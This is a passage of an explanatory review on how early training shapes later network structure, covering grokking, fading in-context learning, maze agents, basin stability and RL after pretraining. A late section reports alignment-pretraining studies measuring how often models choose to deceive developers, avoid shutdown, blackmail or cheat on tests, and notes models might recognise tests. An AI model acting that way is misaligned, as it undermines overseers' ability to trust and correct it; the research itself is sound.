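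When the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network can keep a mixture of them. Of 200 networks trained from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling accuracy on new pairs. Others had middling accuracy only temporarily, including one trained on 1,532 examples that stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs before reaching 100%.

The critical number of examples also depends on the network's history. Networks that began with the generalising circuit kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas a network that started from random weights reached that accuracy with about 2,000. On small data sets, networks that began with the circuit also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. This is path dependence by the test in the first section, and it occurs despite weight decay. Varma and colleagues therefore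 call a single critical size an oversimplification.

Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with some form of regularisation, a pressure towards simpler solutions, but other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself exert a similar pressure. The noise-driven escape theory described earlier, from 2026, is a rival explanation. However, noise from sampling examples cannot explain these results, because Nanda's and Varma's groups both used the whole training set at every step. Delayed improvement may therefore have different causes in different networks.

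Circuit efficiency also does not predict which generalising circuit a network will learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that the circuit depends on the architecture and training settings. One-layer networks without attention used all the available frequencies, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. According to Varma and colleagues, the frequencies a network uses are typically those that were strongest in its random initial weights. The final circuit therefore still reflects those weights after the memorised answers have disappeared.

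### Learning from the prompt, then stopping

In-context learning is a model's ability to use examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues found that this ability can appear during training and later fade. They gave 12-layer transformers eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters and asked for the label of a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The networks could therefore copy the label of a matching picture or recall the label from their weights. To tell these strategies apart, they tested the networks on prompts with new labels, 0 and 1, assigned at random, so that only in-context learning could work.

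Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, even though the training loss kept falling. An earlier study had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so in-context learning had looked permanent. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Using more characters slowed the decline, as did making some characters moderately more common than others, but adding layers did not reliably slow it. If a few characters were too common, in-context learning never appeared.

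Wider networks also kept in-context learning for longer. When the data allowed only one strategy, extra width consistently improved recall but not in-context learning. The benefit in the main experiment therefore probably came from less competition between the two strategies.

Moderate weight decay appeared to stop in-context learning from declining, at least within the training lengths tested. It helped when applied to the layers that process images or to the hidden neurons, but not when applied only to attention. Varma and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for grokking, with in-context learning as the general circuit that needs less weight. If so, the transformers without weight decay moved in the opposite direction to grokking, from a general solution to a more specialised one.

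### Two strategies with a shared part

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer small enough to examine in detail. Each prompt contained two labelled pictures and a third to label, drawn from 12,800 classes. The strategy that replaced in-context learning still used the prompt. The network recalled the correct label from its weights but needed that label to appear somewhere in the prompt. The final network chose the correct label over the other one 98.7% of the time when it was present, even next to the wrong picture, but its accuracy was barely above chance when the label was absent.

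To test which strategy the network was using, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt. In-context learning then gives the label next to the matching picture, while the hybrid strategy gives the label from training. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network used both strategies as it shifted from in-context learning to the hybrid strategy.

In-context learning depends on both layers. The first layer's attention heads attend to the previous position, so each label carries information about the picture before it. The second layer's heads use this information to find the label after the matching picture and copy it to the output. In the hybrid strategy, the second layer still finds a label and copies it, but the first layer's heads now attend to the label itself instead of the picture before it.

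Exchanging layers between stages of the same run confirmed that the second layer changes little when in-context learning disappears. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, every version from after the circuit first formed behaved as it had before the swap, even if it was using in-context learning at the time. Freezing the first layer, by contrast, largely stopped the network's strategy from changing.

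This shared part also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. An untrained network learned very slowly from data that only in-context learning could solve, but much faster when the researchers gave it a frozen second layer from a fully trained network. Because that trained network had once used in-context learning itself, they repeated the test with second layers from networks trained only on data suited to the hybrid strategy. Only layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences helped.

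The hybrid strategy can therefore help in-context learning emerge, but only before the hybrid strategy has fully formed. When Singh and colleagues took networks from an early stage of the hybrid-only training and switched them to the original data, in-context learning appeared temporarily before the hybrid strategy replaced it. Networks from a later stage kept using the hybrid strategy without passing through in-context learning.

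### A small model of the exchange

Singh and colleagues wrote down a loss function that reproduces this competition and cooperation. Suppose in-context learning depends on three parts, a, b and c, and the hybrid strategy depends on d, b and c. If we replace the paper's vectors with single numbers whose correct values are 1, the loss is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ](1 − dbc)² + αa²d².

The constant μ represents the loss that remains if the network relies on in-context learning alone. The last term penalizes keeping both a and d, which represent competing uses of the first layer. The shared parts b and c represent the second layer.

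With μ = α = 0.1 and b = c = 1, in-context learning alone (a = 1, d = 0) has a loss of 0.1, and the hybrid strategy alone (a = 0, d = 1) has a loss of zero. From the first solution, increasing d lowers the loss immediately, and as d grows, the competition term reduces a. If b and c stay at 1, the loss keeps falling until the network reaches the hybrid solution, so the network can get there without noise. If μ is zero, in-context learning alone already has zero loss, and training does not move the network away from it.

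In the full model, d is a vector with 160 entries, while a, b and c have 20 each. This makes the hybrid strategy slower to learn, so in-context learning appears first. In the simulations, the hybrid strategy also got slightly worse briefly before it took over. Singh and colleagues then found a similar setback that they had missed in the transformer's loss curve.

The model suggests that in-context learning would last if it were as accurate as the hybrid strategy. It may be less accurate because it has to match two different pictures of the same character. When Singh and colleagues made the matching picture in the prompt identical to the one the network had to label, in-context learning persisted. With the same change, it also persisted in a 12-layer transformer, but this comparison is less conclusive because in-context learning had not completely faded there without the change.

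### A general method that gives way to a specialised one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a numerical task in which the best possible predictions are known exactly. Each prompt was a series of input-output pairs, with each output computed from its input using eight hidden coefficients, plus noise. A two-layer transformer had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. In each training run, the coefficients came either from a fixed list of M sets, called tasks, with M between 1 and 32,768, or from an unlimited supply.

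One way to predict the outputs is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the prompt and also works on tasks outside the list. The other is a specialised method that works out which tasks on the list best match the prompt. Suppose there is a single coefficient, the list contains only 1 and −1, and the prompt shows an input of 1 with an output of 0.5. With the paper's noise level, ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 0.44, while the specialised method estimates it as 0.999. The specialised estimate is better if the coefficient comes from the list, but the ridge estimate is better if the task is new and its coefficient is 0.5.

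For intermediate values of M, the transformers first moved towards ridge regression and later towards the specialised method, and their error on new tasks fell and then rose. The specialised method has the lower expected training loss for any finite list, so its eventual success is not surprising. Carroll and colleagues explain the early appearance of ridge regression by a trade-off between fit and complexity that shifts during training, as in the free energy formula. They support this with estimates of the learning coefficient, which describe the network as a whole. Their other main measurements compare the network's outputs with those of the two methods. Neither kind of measurement can show whether the specialised method reuses parts of the general one, as the hybrid strategy does in Singh and colleagues' network.

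### Learning one goal after another

Brown and Young changed the goal during training to see what remained of the old one. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach an object in an 8 × 8 maze, with a new maze in every episode. In the main set of 108 agents, 12 trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then on a second. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

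These agents never had to choose between two objects during training, so Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes containing two objects. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

An agent's choices were consistent enough for 24 scores, one per object, to summarise them. If V_A and V_B are the scores of objects A and B, the probability of choosing A over B is

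1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B))).

Under this formula, an agent that picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time should pick A over C 90% of the time, because the odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the more popular object correctly in 89.7% of cases.

The scores showed that agents valued features of the objects, usually shape more than colour, and that the first goal still affected their preferences after training on the second. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the second goal's other feature.

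### Predicting preferences from training history

To predict these effects, Brown and Young developed the latent policy gradient, which simulates training with ten adjustable numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. An object's value is φ·Sw, where φ lists its colour and shape, w contains the ten numbers, and the matrix S describes how readily the agent learns about each feature and how learning about one affects the others. In each stage, the simulation adjusts w by gradient ascent to make the agent more likely to reach the current goal. An entropy bonus of strength τ stops the goal's value from growing once it reaches 1/τ.

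If a stage has only one object, training moves w in a single direction until the goal reaches the required value. This is the shortest move that works, as in the earlier example of fitting the sum of two weights.

The table shows the result when the required value is 1, all features start at zero, and the agent learns about each feature separately and equally easily.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
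|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

After training on red diamonds, a red cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. The second stage adds only the remaining 0.5, split equally between red and cross. It contains no diamonds, so their value does not fall. In this simplified case, an agent that has just trained on red crosses would still prefer a red diamond.

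The order of the goals makes no difference in the simulation if they share no feature. With blue diamonds and red crosses, for example, all four features end at 0.5 in either order. This agrees with the experiments, where order had a strong effect only when the two goals shared a feature.

Some of the real features were easier to learn than others. According to the fitted matrix, training on red crosses raises the value of crosses about twice as much as it raises the value of red. Training on red diamonds raises the value of red slightly more than that of diamonds.

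To fit and test the method, Brown and Young added 190 agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in some of their mazes. In each fit, they used a single set of 57 constants for all the agents. The table gives the average prediction error on agents outside the fit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions. The first column of results is for training histories left out of the fit. For the second, they fitted the method to agents with one goal and tested it on agents with two.

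| Prediction method | Unseen histories | One goal to two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradient | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same method, ignoring order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same method, last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Even the best 24 scores for each agent, fitted directly to its choices, leave an error of 0.092. Brown and Young fitted the latent policy gradient to all the data and got an error of 0.151, which is about 79% of the way from the error of equal probabilities down to 0.092.

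Knowing the earlier goal clearly improves the predictions over those of the last-stage method, which is good evidence of path dependence. Knowing the order of the two goals adds little on average. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so the individual differences also include some chance variation.

The maze study is an early example of developmental cognitive interpretability, a research programme for predicting how an AI system will behave in new situations by modelling how its goals and motivations develop. The programme rests on four assumptions: (1) behaviour outside training has some structure, (2) a few understandable variables can capture that structure, (3) the training history is enough to predict how those variables change, and (4) the relationships found in some systems will hold for similar ones with new training histories. The maze results support all four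 on a small scale, but researchers have yet to test the last two directly in language models.

### What removes early structure

These examples differ in what later training does to the earlier solution.

| Network | What remains | What fades | What drives the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Frequencies favoured by the initial weights | Memorised answers | Weight decay |
| Character labelling | Second-layer copying heads | The first layer's original role | A small advantage in loss, and competition for the first layer |
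| Regression | Not identified | Ridge regression | Lower loss from specialising |
| Mazes | Preferences for features of the first goal | Little, when the goals share no feature | Nothing acts directly on the absent features |

Weight decay removes the first solution in modular addition but protects it in character labelling. Its effect depends on which of the competing solutions needs larger weights. More data can also protect a general solution, since the modular addition networks lost theirs when the researchers removed training examples.

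The old preferences in the maze agents survived without any such protection, because nothing in the second stage trained against them. The latent policy gradient predicts that training would lower the old goal's value if that goal appeared beside the new one and earned no reward, because choosing it would make the agent less likely to reach the new goal. Training for longer on the new goal alone would not have this effect. Brown and Young measured only choices, so their study shows that the preferences persisted, but not which parts of the network carried them.

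### The limits of designed tasks

Grokking in modular addition is abrupt partly because the task has two very different kinds of solution and, according to Varma and colleagues, none in between. A language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and other skills. These circuits probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they form. One circuit may replace another gradually, or improve one skill without changing others. Efficiency is also harder to define when no single circuit can do the whole task.

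Measuring these changes usually requires knowing what to look for. Nanda and colleagues could track the addition circuit only because they had identified its five frequencies in the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when grokking would happen. Singh and colleagues at first described the later strategy in the character-labelling task as recall from the weights. They identified it as a hybrid only with further tests, even though they had built the task to separate the possible strategies.

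Designed tasks are also a poor guide to timing in other settings. Language contains many different words, some much more common than others, and both properties slowed the loss of in-context learning in the small transformers. A language model might therefore lose the ability very slowly or not at all, and the experiments don't show how much training on text would be equivalent to 50 million steps on pictures of characters.

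The maze results have a similar limitation. Every object combined one colour and one shape, which suits a model that adds up the values of separate features. If a goal depended on how features combine, or on something the researchers had not listed, the ten numbers might not be enough to describe it.

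## What larger networks show about early structure

Researchers who study ordinary vision and language models have to look for the effects of early training indirectly, because tasks that use photographs or web text don't have two known solutions. They can check whether the weights stay in the region they reached early, whether the network keeps responding to the same features of its input, or whether its behaviour stays the same. The answers often differ for the same network.

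### Copying a training run

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues measured how early in training a network's final region of weight space is determined. They trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, made two copies of it partway through, and trained both on the same images but in different random batches. At the end of training, they measured the classification error along the straight line between the two copies' weights. The error barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its two ends. If there is no barrier, the copies share a basin, a connected region of low loss.

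Copies made at the very start of training ended up in different basins. The barrier between copies nearly vanished when they were made at epoch 2 or 3 of a 200-epoch run (1% to 1.5% of the way through). Several other image networks behaved similarly. A network trained with a constant learning rate did too, so later cuts in the learning rate are not the cause.

One explanation comes from the two-neuron teacher-student model, where a small disturbance can change which student neuron matches which teacher neuron only until the student's neurons separate. Suppose the teacher's vectors are at right angles and two students match the teacher's neurons in opposite ways. Halfway along the line between the students' weights, both neurons have length 0.71 and point midway between the teacher's vectors. The loss is zero at both ends of the line but 0.091 at this midpoint, about the same as on the plateau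 before the neurons separate. The two students compute the same function, so a loss barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they have learned different things.

In Fort and colleagues' experiments, however, copies in different basins also disagreed about more test images than copies in the same basin. The later the researchers made the copies, the less the copies disagreed, and this trend continued past the point where the barrier disappeared. Training therefore settles which basin the network ends up in before it settles the network's exact behaviour.

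Networks keep learning useful features long after they settle into a basin. Fort and colleagues tracked this learning with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel changed rapidly for a few epochs and then at a slower, steady rate. To test how useful it had become, they trained networks normally up to a chosen epoch and then continued with a linearised version, which keeps the kernel fixed as in lazy training. Switching after three or four epochs gave a third or less of the error they got by using the linearised version from the start. But the linearised version matched a fully trained network only if they waited until epoch 30 to 90. Useful feature learning therefore continued until 15% to 45% of the way through training.

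### A sensitive phase and a narrower one

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, used a much smaller disturbance. They trained pairs of image networks from the same initial weights on the same batches in the same order, and at one point in training shifted one network's weights by a distance of about 0.0000001. For VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, the shift led to a large barrier only if they made it within the first 2,500 iterations and compared the networks after that point. The path of the weights also changed direction at about iteration 2,500. In ResNet-20, the turning point came between iterations 100 and 500.

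The two-neuron model explains why sensitivity ends, but not why such tiny early changes so reliably matter. Near the saddle, a difference between its neurons grows as e^(0.60t), so a difference of 0.0000001 would take about 27 units of time to reach size 1. But a disturbance that small can reverse the assignment only if the neurons differ by even less when it occurs, which is very unlikely with ordinary random weights. Such changes may matter in large networks because many neurons are nearly tied, or because the finite steps of SGD amplify small differences in a way that gradient flow does not.

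After the turning point, the kernel kept changing, but its distance from an earlier reference point rose and then levelled off, so Zhou and colleagues describe the later phase as movement inside a narrow cone. This phase is not lazy training, because even within it, switching to linearised training later generally gave higher test accuracy. Neither of the standard regimes describes the whole run, which begins with rapid feature learning and continues with a slower, more limited kind. All these experiments used CIFAR-10, and other kinds of data might give different results.

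Both studies show that chance events early in training have lasting effects on the weights and on individual predictions. This is path dependence, but neither study reports lasting damage to accuracy like that caused by early blurring. The measurements also don't show what ends the sensitive phase. The barrier disappears at about the time the kernel starts to change more slowly, but one need not cause the other. Both could happen because the large errors at the start of training shrink.

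### Robustness that fades

A useful property can also weaken while the training data stay the same. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared an image network's responses to clean photographs and to copies degraded by noise, blur or similar defects. In the first layers of a ResNet-18, the two responses were most similar early in training and then became steadily less similar. The deeper layers did not show this steady decline.

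They then tested whether protecting the first layers would improve accuracy on spoiled images. A ResNet-50 trained normally for 90 epochs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified 39.2% of spoiled images correctly. When the researchers stopped updating its first layers early in training, accuracy rose to 42.5%. When they returned these layers to an earlier state partway through training and then trained them slowly, it rose to 43.1%. The benefit varied widely between designs. On a standard index of errors on spoiled images, where lower is better, a wider ResNet-50 improved from 88.0 to 76.5, while MobileViT-S, a small network, improved only from 89.8 to 88.5.

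Yang and colleagues combined their two methods with five common training techniques, and in nine of the ten combinations accuracy on clean photographs fell by 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points. This suggests why the robustness fades. Most of the training images are clean, so changes to the first layers that help with those images lower the loss even if they make the network worse at handling noise. Similarly, small transformers switched from ridge regression to a specialised method with a lower training loss. The result is unexpected under the basic linear model, in which a network with enough hidden neurons never loses a mode while the data stay the same.

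The evidence that robustness emerges early is weaker than the evidence that it fades. Yang and colleagues froze the first layers of a ResNet-18 at different epochs, from 0 to 40. Freezing at any of these epochs worked better than normal training, and freezing earlier worked slightly better. But layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random initial weights, so training has not built anything in them. Random filters may respond to clean and noisy images in similar ways, or freezing the first layers may push the rest of the network towards coarser features. Either would explain the benefit even if no robust structure forms early in training.

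### Expansion and compression in language models

For language models, Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), counted how many directions a model's internal activity effectively uses. They ran 15,000 passages of text through saved versions of public models and recorded the last layer's activity at the end of each passage. If a fraction pᵢ of the variation in this activity lies along direction i, the effective rank is

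exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …).

Two equally important directions give an effective rank of 2, while a 90–10 split gives 1.38.

Pretraining went through three phases in OLMo-2 and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The effective rank first fell sharply, then grew to two or three times its size, and finally fell again as the variation became concentrated in the strongest directions. The training loss did not show these phases, falling almost steadily throughout.

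The linear network with modes of strength 4 and 1 reproduces the first two phases. Its hidden activity varies along each mode in proportion to the mode's current strength. Both strengths start at 0.001, so the effective rank starts at 2. It drops to 1.03 when the strong mode is half learned and rises to 1.65 by the end of training. The network shows no later contraction, because the weak mode never loses strength.

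Li and colleagues obtained all three phases from a simple model in which a linear layer produces features and a second layer uses them to predict one of several classes. The contraction occurred only when some classes were more common than others and the features had fewer dimensions than there were classes. If either condition was missing, the effective rank rose and levelled off. Both conditions hold in language models, where some words are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of internal dimensions. Common classes separated first, and the rare ones then had to reuse directions that were already strong. Frequent skills also come first in the models of skill learning.

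The phases coincided with changes in what the models could do. During the expansion, their predictions came to match the statistics of short word sequences in the training text. Accuracy on trivia questions improved mostly during the contraction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are correlational. The initial collapse, for instance, occurred while the learning rate was increasing, so the learning-rate schedule could have caused it.

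Effective rank is also a poor measure of whether a particular feature survives, because a model could replace all its features with new ones and keep the same effective rank. The strongest directions are not necessarily the most useful. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, keeping only the ten strongest directions cut accuracy on science questions from 84% to 23%, but removing the strongest directions had little effect.

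Later training stages changed the effective rank in opposite directions. In Tülu 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model, the effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and during direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during RL. After RL, the model solved more competition maths problems within 16 attempts than it had before, but fewer within 256. This fits the softmax selection model, in which common successful answers crowd out rarer ones.

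### Reinforcement learning on half-trained models

If RL selects among existing behaviours, it should work only once pretraining has produced behaviours worth selecting. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early that happens. They pretrained a billion-parameter language model on 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words), about a fifth of them from mathematical text. They then applied RL to versions saved during pretraining, rewarding correct final answers to maths problems.

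After 4 billion tokens, RL already raised the share of primary-school word problems that the model solved in one attempt from about 2% to about 18%. After 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. Models that solved more problems before RL also tended to solve more after it, as selection predicts.

Among the earliest versions, those trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens, chance affected whether a run improved. Some runs failed even though they started from the same weights as successful ones. In one example, a successful run and a failed one had nearly identical training rewards, but on held-out problems the failed run earned only the small reward for formatting its answers correctly. Chance in early sampling also made runs diverge in the toy models of RL. But a shortage of sampled successes may not fully explain the failures. In a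 separate test, raising the number of attempts per problem from 5 to 64 made little difference to the final accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues argue that RL expands what a model can do when it comes directly after pretraining. In their experiments, it raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts as well as the share solved in one. When RL followed supervised fine-tuning, the 32-attempt figure fell slightly. But selection alone can produce the first result, by making correct answers the model could already give more likely. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.002, the model finds it within 32 attempts 6% of the time. Raising that probability to 0.05 increases the figure to 81%.

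In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of RL also depends on the difficulty of the task. They pretrained models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on worked examples of reasoning and then used RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent even after fine-tuning. This can also happen in the softmax model, given enough training. Shen and colleagues also predicted performance after RL from the pretraining loss, and found that models with more pretraining improved faster.

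In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the gain from RL on competition problems depended more on pretraining data than on model size. RL was less effective on these problems, but it helped much more after the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining. Using a model four times as large did not increase the gain. RL also preserved other abilities from pretraining, leaving scores on six tests unrelated to maths almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Bansal and colleagues ended each run after the RL stage, so they did not test whether the effects of RL would survive a return to pretraining.

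### One format takes over

The clearest test of selection comes from models pretrained on data with several recognisable ways of answering the same kind of question. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and one billion parameters on mixtures of mathematical text and worked solutions. The solutions in TinyGSM were short computer programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 used code in a different format, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary language. The researchers then applied RL with a reward for correct answers and tracked which format the models used.

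Nearly all the answers soon followed a single format. In one small model, 62% of answers initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% used TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's became dominant within one pass through the training questions. The softmax model predicts this shift if answers in TinyGSM's format are more often correct.

Two other results don't fit the basic model. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining hardly changed the initial mix of formats, and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate at the start of RL, but this time OpenMathInstruct1 came to dominate and overall accuracy fell. In a one-billion-parameter model, ordinary language became the dominant format even though it was initially the rarest and TinyGSM was more accurate. Under the softmax equation with fixed rewards, an action that is both rarer and less rewarding than another can never overtake it.

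The rewards probably weren't fixed, because a format can become more accurate with practice. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at learning to solve problems in ordinary language. *Physics of RL* allows for such improvement. The measured accuracies may also be misleading, because a model might use one format mainly for easier questions. We can't separate these explanations without testing the same questions in each format.

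Zhao and colleagues also strengthened the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, raising its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01. As predicted, some answers in ordinary language survived alongside those in TinyGSM's format. Accuracy in a single attempt was about the same with either penalty. The share of problems solved within 64 attempts stayed stable with the stronger penalty, but with the weaker one it had declined by the end of training. Pretraining therefore supplies the formats, but neither their initial frequency nor their accuracy at that stage is enough to predict which will last.

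### Documents about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on the text about AI in its pretraining data. The study compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first version used ordinary data, and the second used ordinary data with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth used ordinary data plus invented documents, such as news reports and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one version's data and well in the other's.

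The researchers then gave each model short scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, and none were based on the second set.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, related questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
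| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AI had a large effect and documents about misaligned AI had a small one, but only the large effect carried over to the new questions.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The behaviour survived this second training stage, but the safety examples in that stage mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, not the deception or power-seeking in the test questions. The result therefore resembles the maze agents' lasting preference for features of their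 first goal, which later training did nothing to oppose. It doesn't show that the behaviour would survive training that rewarded the opposite.

The model that had read about misbehaving AI ended up making fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to suppress in later training. If so, something the model learned from the documents survived even though their effect on its behaviour reversed. Similarly, two networks with equal outputs can respond differently to further training. The researchers didn't examine the models' internal features, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

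Timing had little effect on the benefit of documents about aligned AI. The final model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time when Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning, and 13.2% of the time when they added them throughout. The late addition used about a tenth as many tokens. Before fine-tuning, it had a larger effect than adding documents throughout training. These results are closer to ordinary forgetting, in which the most recent data have the most influence, and are the opposite of what a critical period would produce.

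Each version came from a single pretraining run, because repeating the runs would have been too expensive. The researchers tried different wordings of the questions but could not measure how much the results vary between runs. The smaller differences could be due to chance, although a fall from 45% to 9% is much harder to explain that way. The test is also narrow, since choosing the better of two described actions is not the same as behaving well in a long task.

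### Whether the effect outlasts reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same kind of documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers added the documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later training that prepares a model for use. One version of the model trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

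The effect depended on how closely the test resembled the documents. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on documents about aligned AI doing best. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions without matching documents.

The differences between versions largely disappeared in more realistic tests. In seven tests based on conversations or written scenarios, the version given documents about aligned AI and the version given documents about misaligned AI generally scored about the same. The aligned-AI version did better in a scenario that gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, but the misaligned-AI version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the version with no added documents. In tests where the model acted as an agent,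 such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

RL may have erased the effect, or the documents may never have influenced behaviour in those settings. Showing that RL erased it would require a clear difference on the same realistic tests before RL that disappeared afterwards. OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that adding the documents earlier might have had a more lasting effect. Since both kinds of document could improve scores, the benefit may have come from making alignment a more prominent concept in the model, not from the conduct the documents described. The documents might also have made the model better at recognising tests, which would improve its scores without making it better behaved.

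The softmax model predicts that an early lead for aligned reasoning will grow, but only if aligned and misaligned reasoning both occur during training. Maths and coding problems may seldom call for either. Nobody measured how often they occurred in these runs, so the lack of a lasting difference neither supports nor contradicts the prediction.

Geodesic Research, the group behind the original study, says the field has not yet seriously tested how far good preparation before RL can protect a model. It reports that alignment has already deteriorated during extended RL in replications of its work. It now plans to prepare large open models in different ways and then train them with RL on long agentic tasks. The main model has 120 billion parameters and roughly the abilities of o4-mini, which should make the results easier to compare with OpenAI's.

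## Why so few such models exist

Solved models of a single training stage are common. Models that follow structure through a change of data or objective are rarer, though more exist than a newcomer might guess. The survey by Simon and colleagues, published in April 2026 and revised in November, gives a rough measure of the difference.

### What the survey contains

The survey's section on solvable models covers deep linear networks, which are linear in the data; linearised networks, which are linear in the weights, as in lazy training; and models that are nonlinear in both. *Solvable Idealized Settings*, a reading list compiled from that section, contains 74 works. The table counts them by the words in their titles.

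| Kind of model | Works | Title mentions transfer or fine-tuning | Title mentions generalisation, implicit bias or implicit regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in the data | 24 | 1 | 8 |
| Linear in the weights | 24 | 2 | 5 |
| Nonlinear in both | 26 | 0 | 2 |

(Implicit bias and implicit regularisation both refer to the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.)

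A count of titles is crude because it misses *From Lazy to Rich*, which is on the list and covers networks that move from one task to another. The list also omits about ten works that the survey cites in the same section, though none of their titles is about transfer or fine-tuning.

No title in the survey's full bibliography contains "continual" or "forgetting". The bibliography also omits Lee, Goldt and Saxe's teacher-student model from 2021, Braun and colleagues' linear networks with prior knowledge from 2022, and Kleinman and colleagues' two-pathway model from 2023. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how many models of change exist, but better evidence that the people who wrote it, including many active theorists, don't treat change as a central problem.

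Their ten open research directions support this reading, since none is about what happens to learned structure when the data or the objective changes. The closest is about the sense in which differently trained large models learn similar representations, which is a question about finished networks.

Other theorists do raise the subject. In the slides *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, Telgarsky calls for a unified theory of curriculum, covering the proportions of different data in pretraining and the shaping of rewards. Telgarsky also expects that describing the path gradient descent follows would help explain how pretraining and later training differ in the features they cover.

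### Equations that do not close

The mathematical explanation for the shortage has the firmest support, because anyone can check it on a small example. Linear models need very little information about the data. Suppose a two-layer linear network with one input x outputs abx, and the target is Sx. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write its gradient flow as

da/dt = b E[x²](S − ab), db/dt = a E[x²](S − ab),

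where E[x²] is the average of x² over the data. Two data sets with the same E[x²] produce identical training curves, however different they are in other respects.

Now take a single neuron that receives the signal z = wx and outputs z + z², with x as the target. If the inputs are symmetric around zero, gradient flow gives

dw/dt = (1 − w)E[x²] − 2w³E[x⁴].

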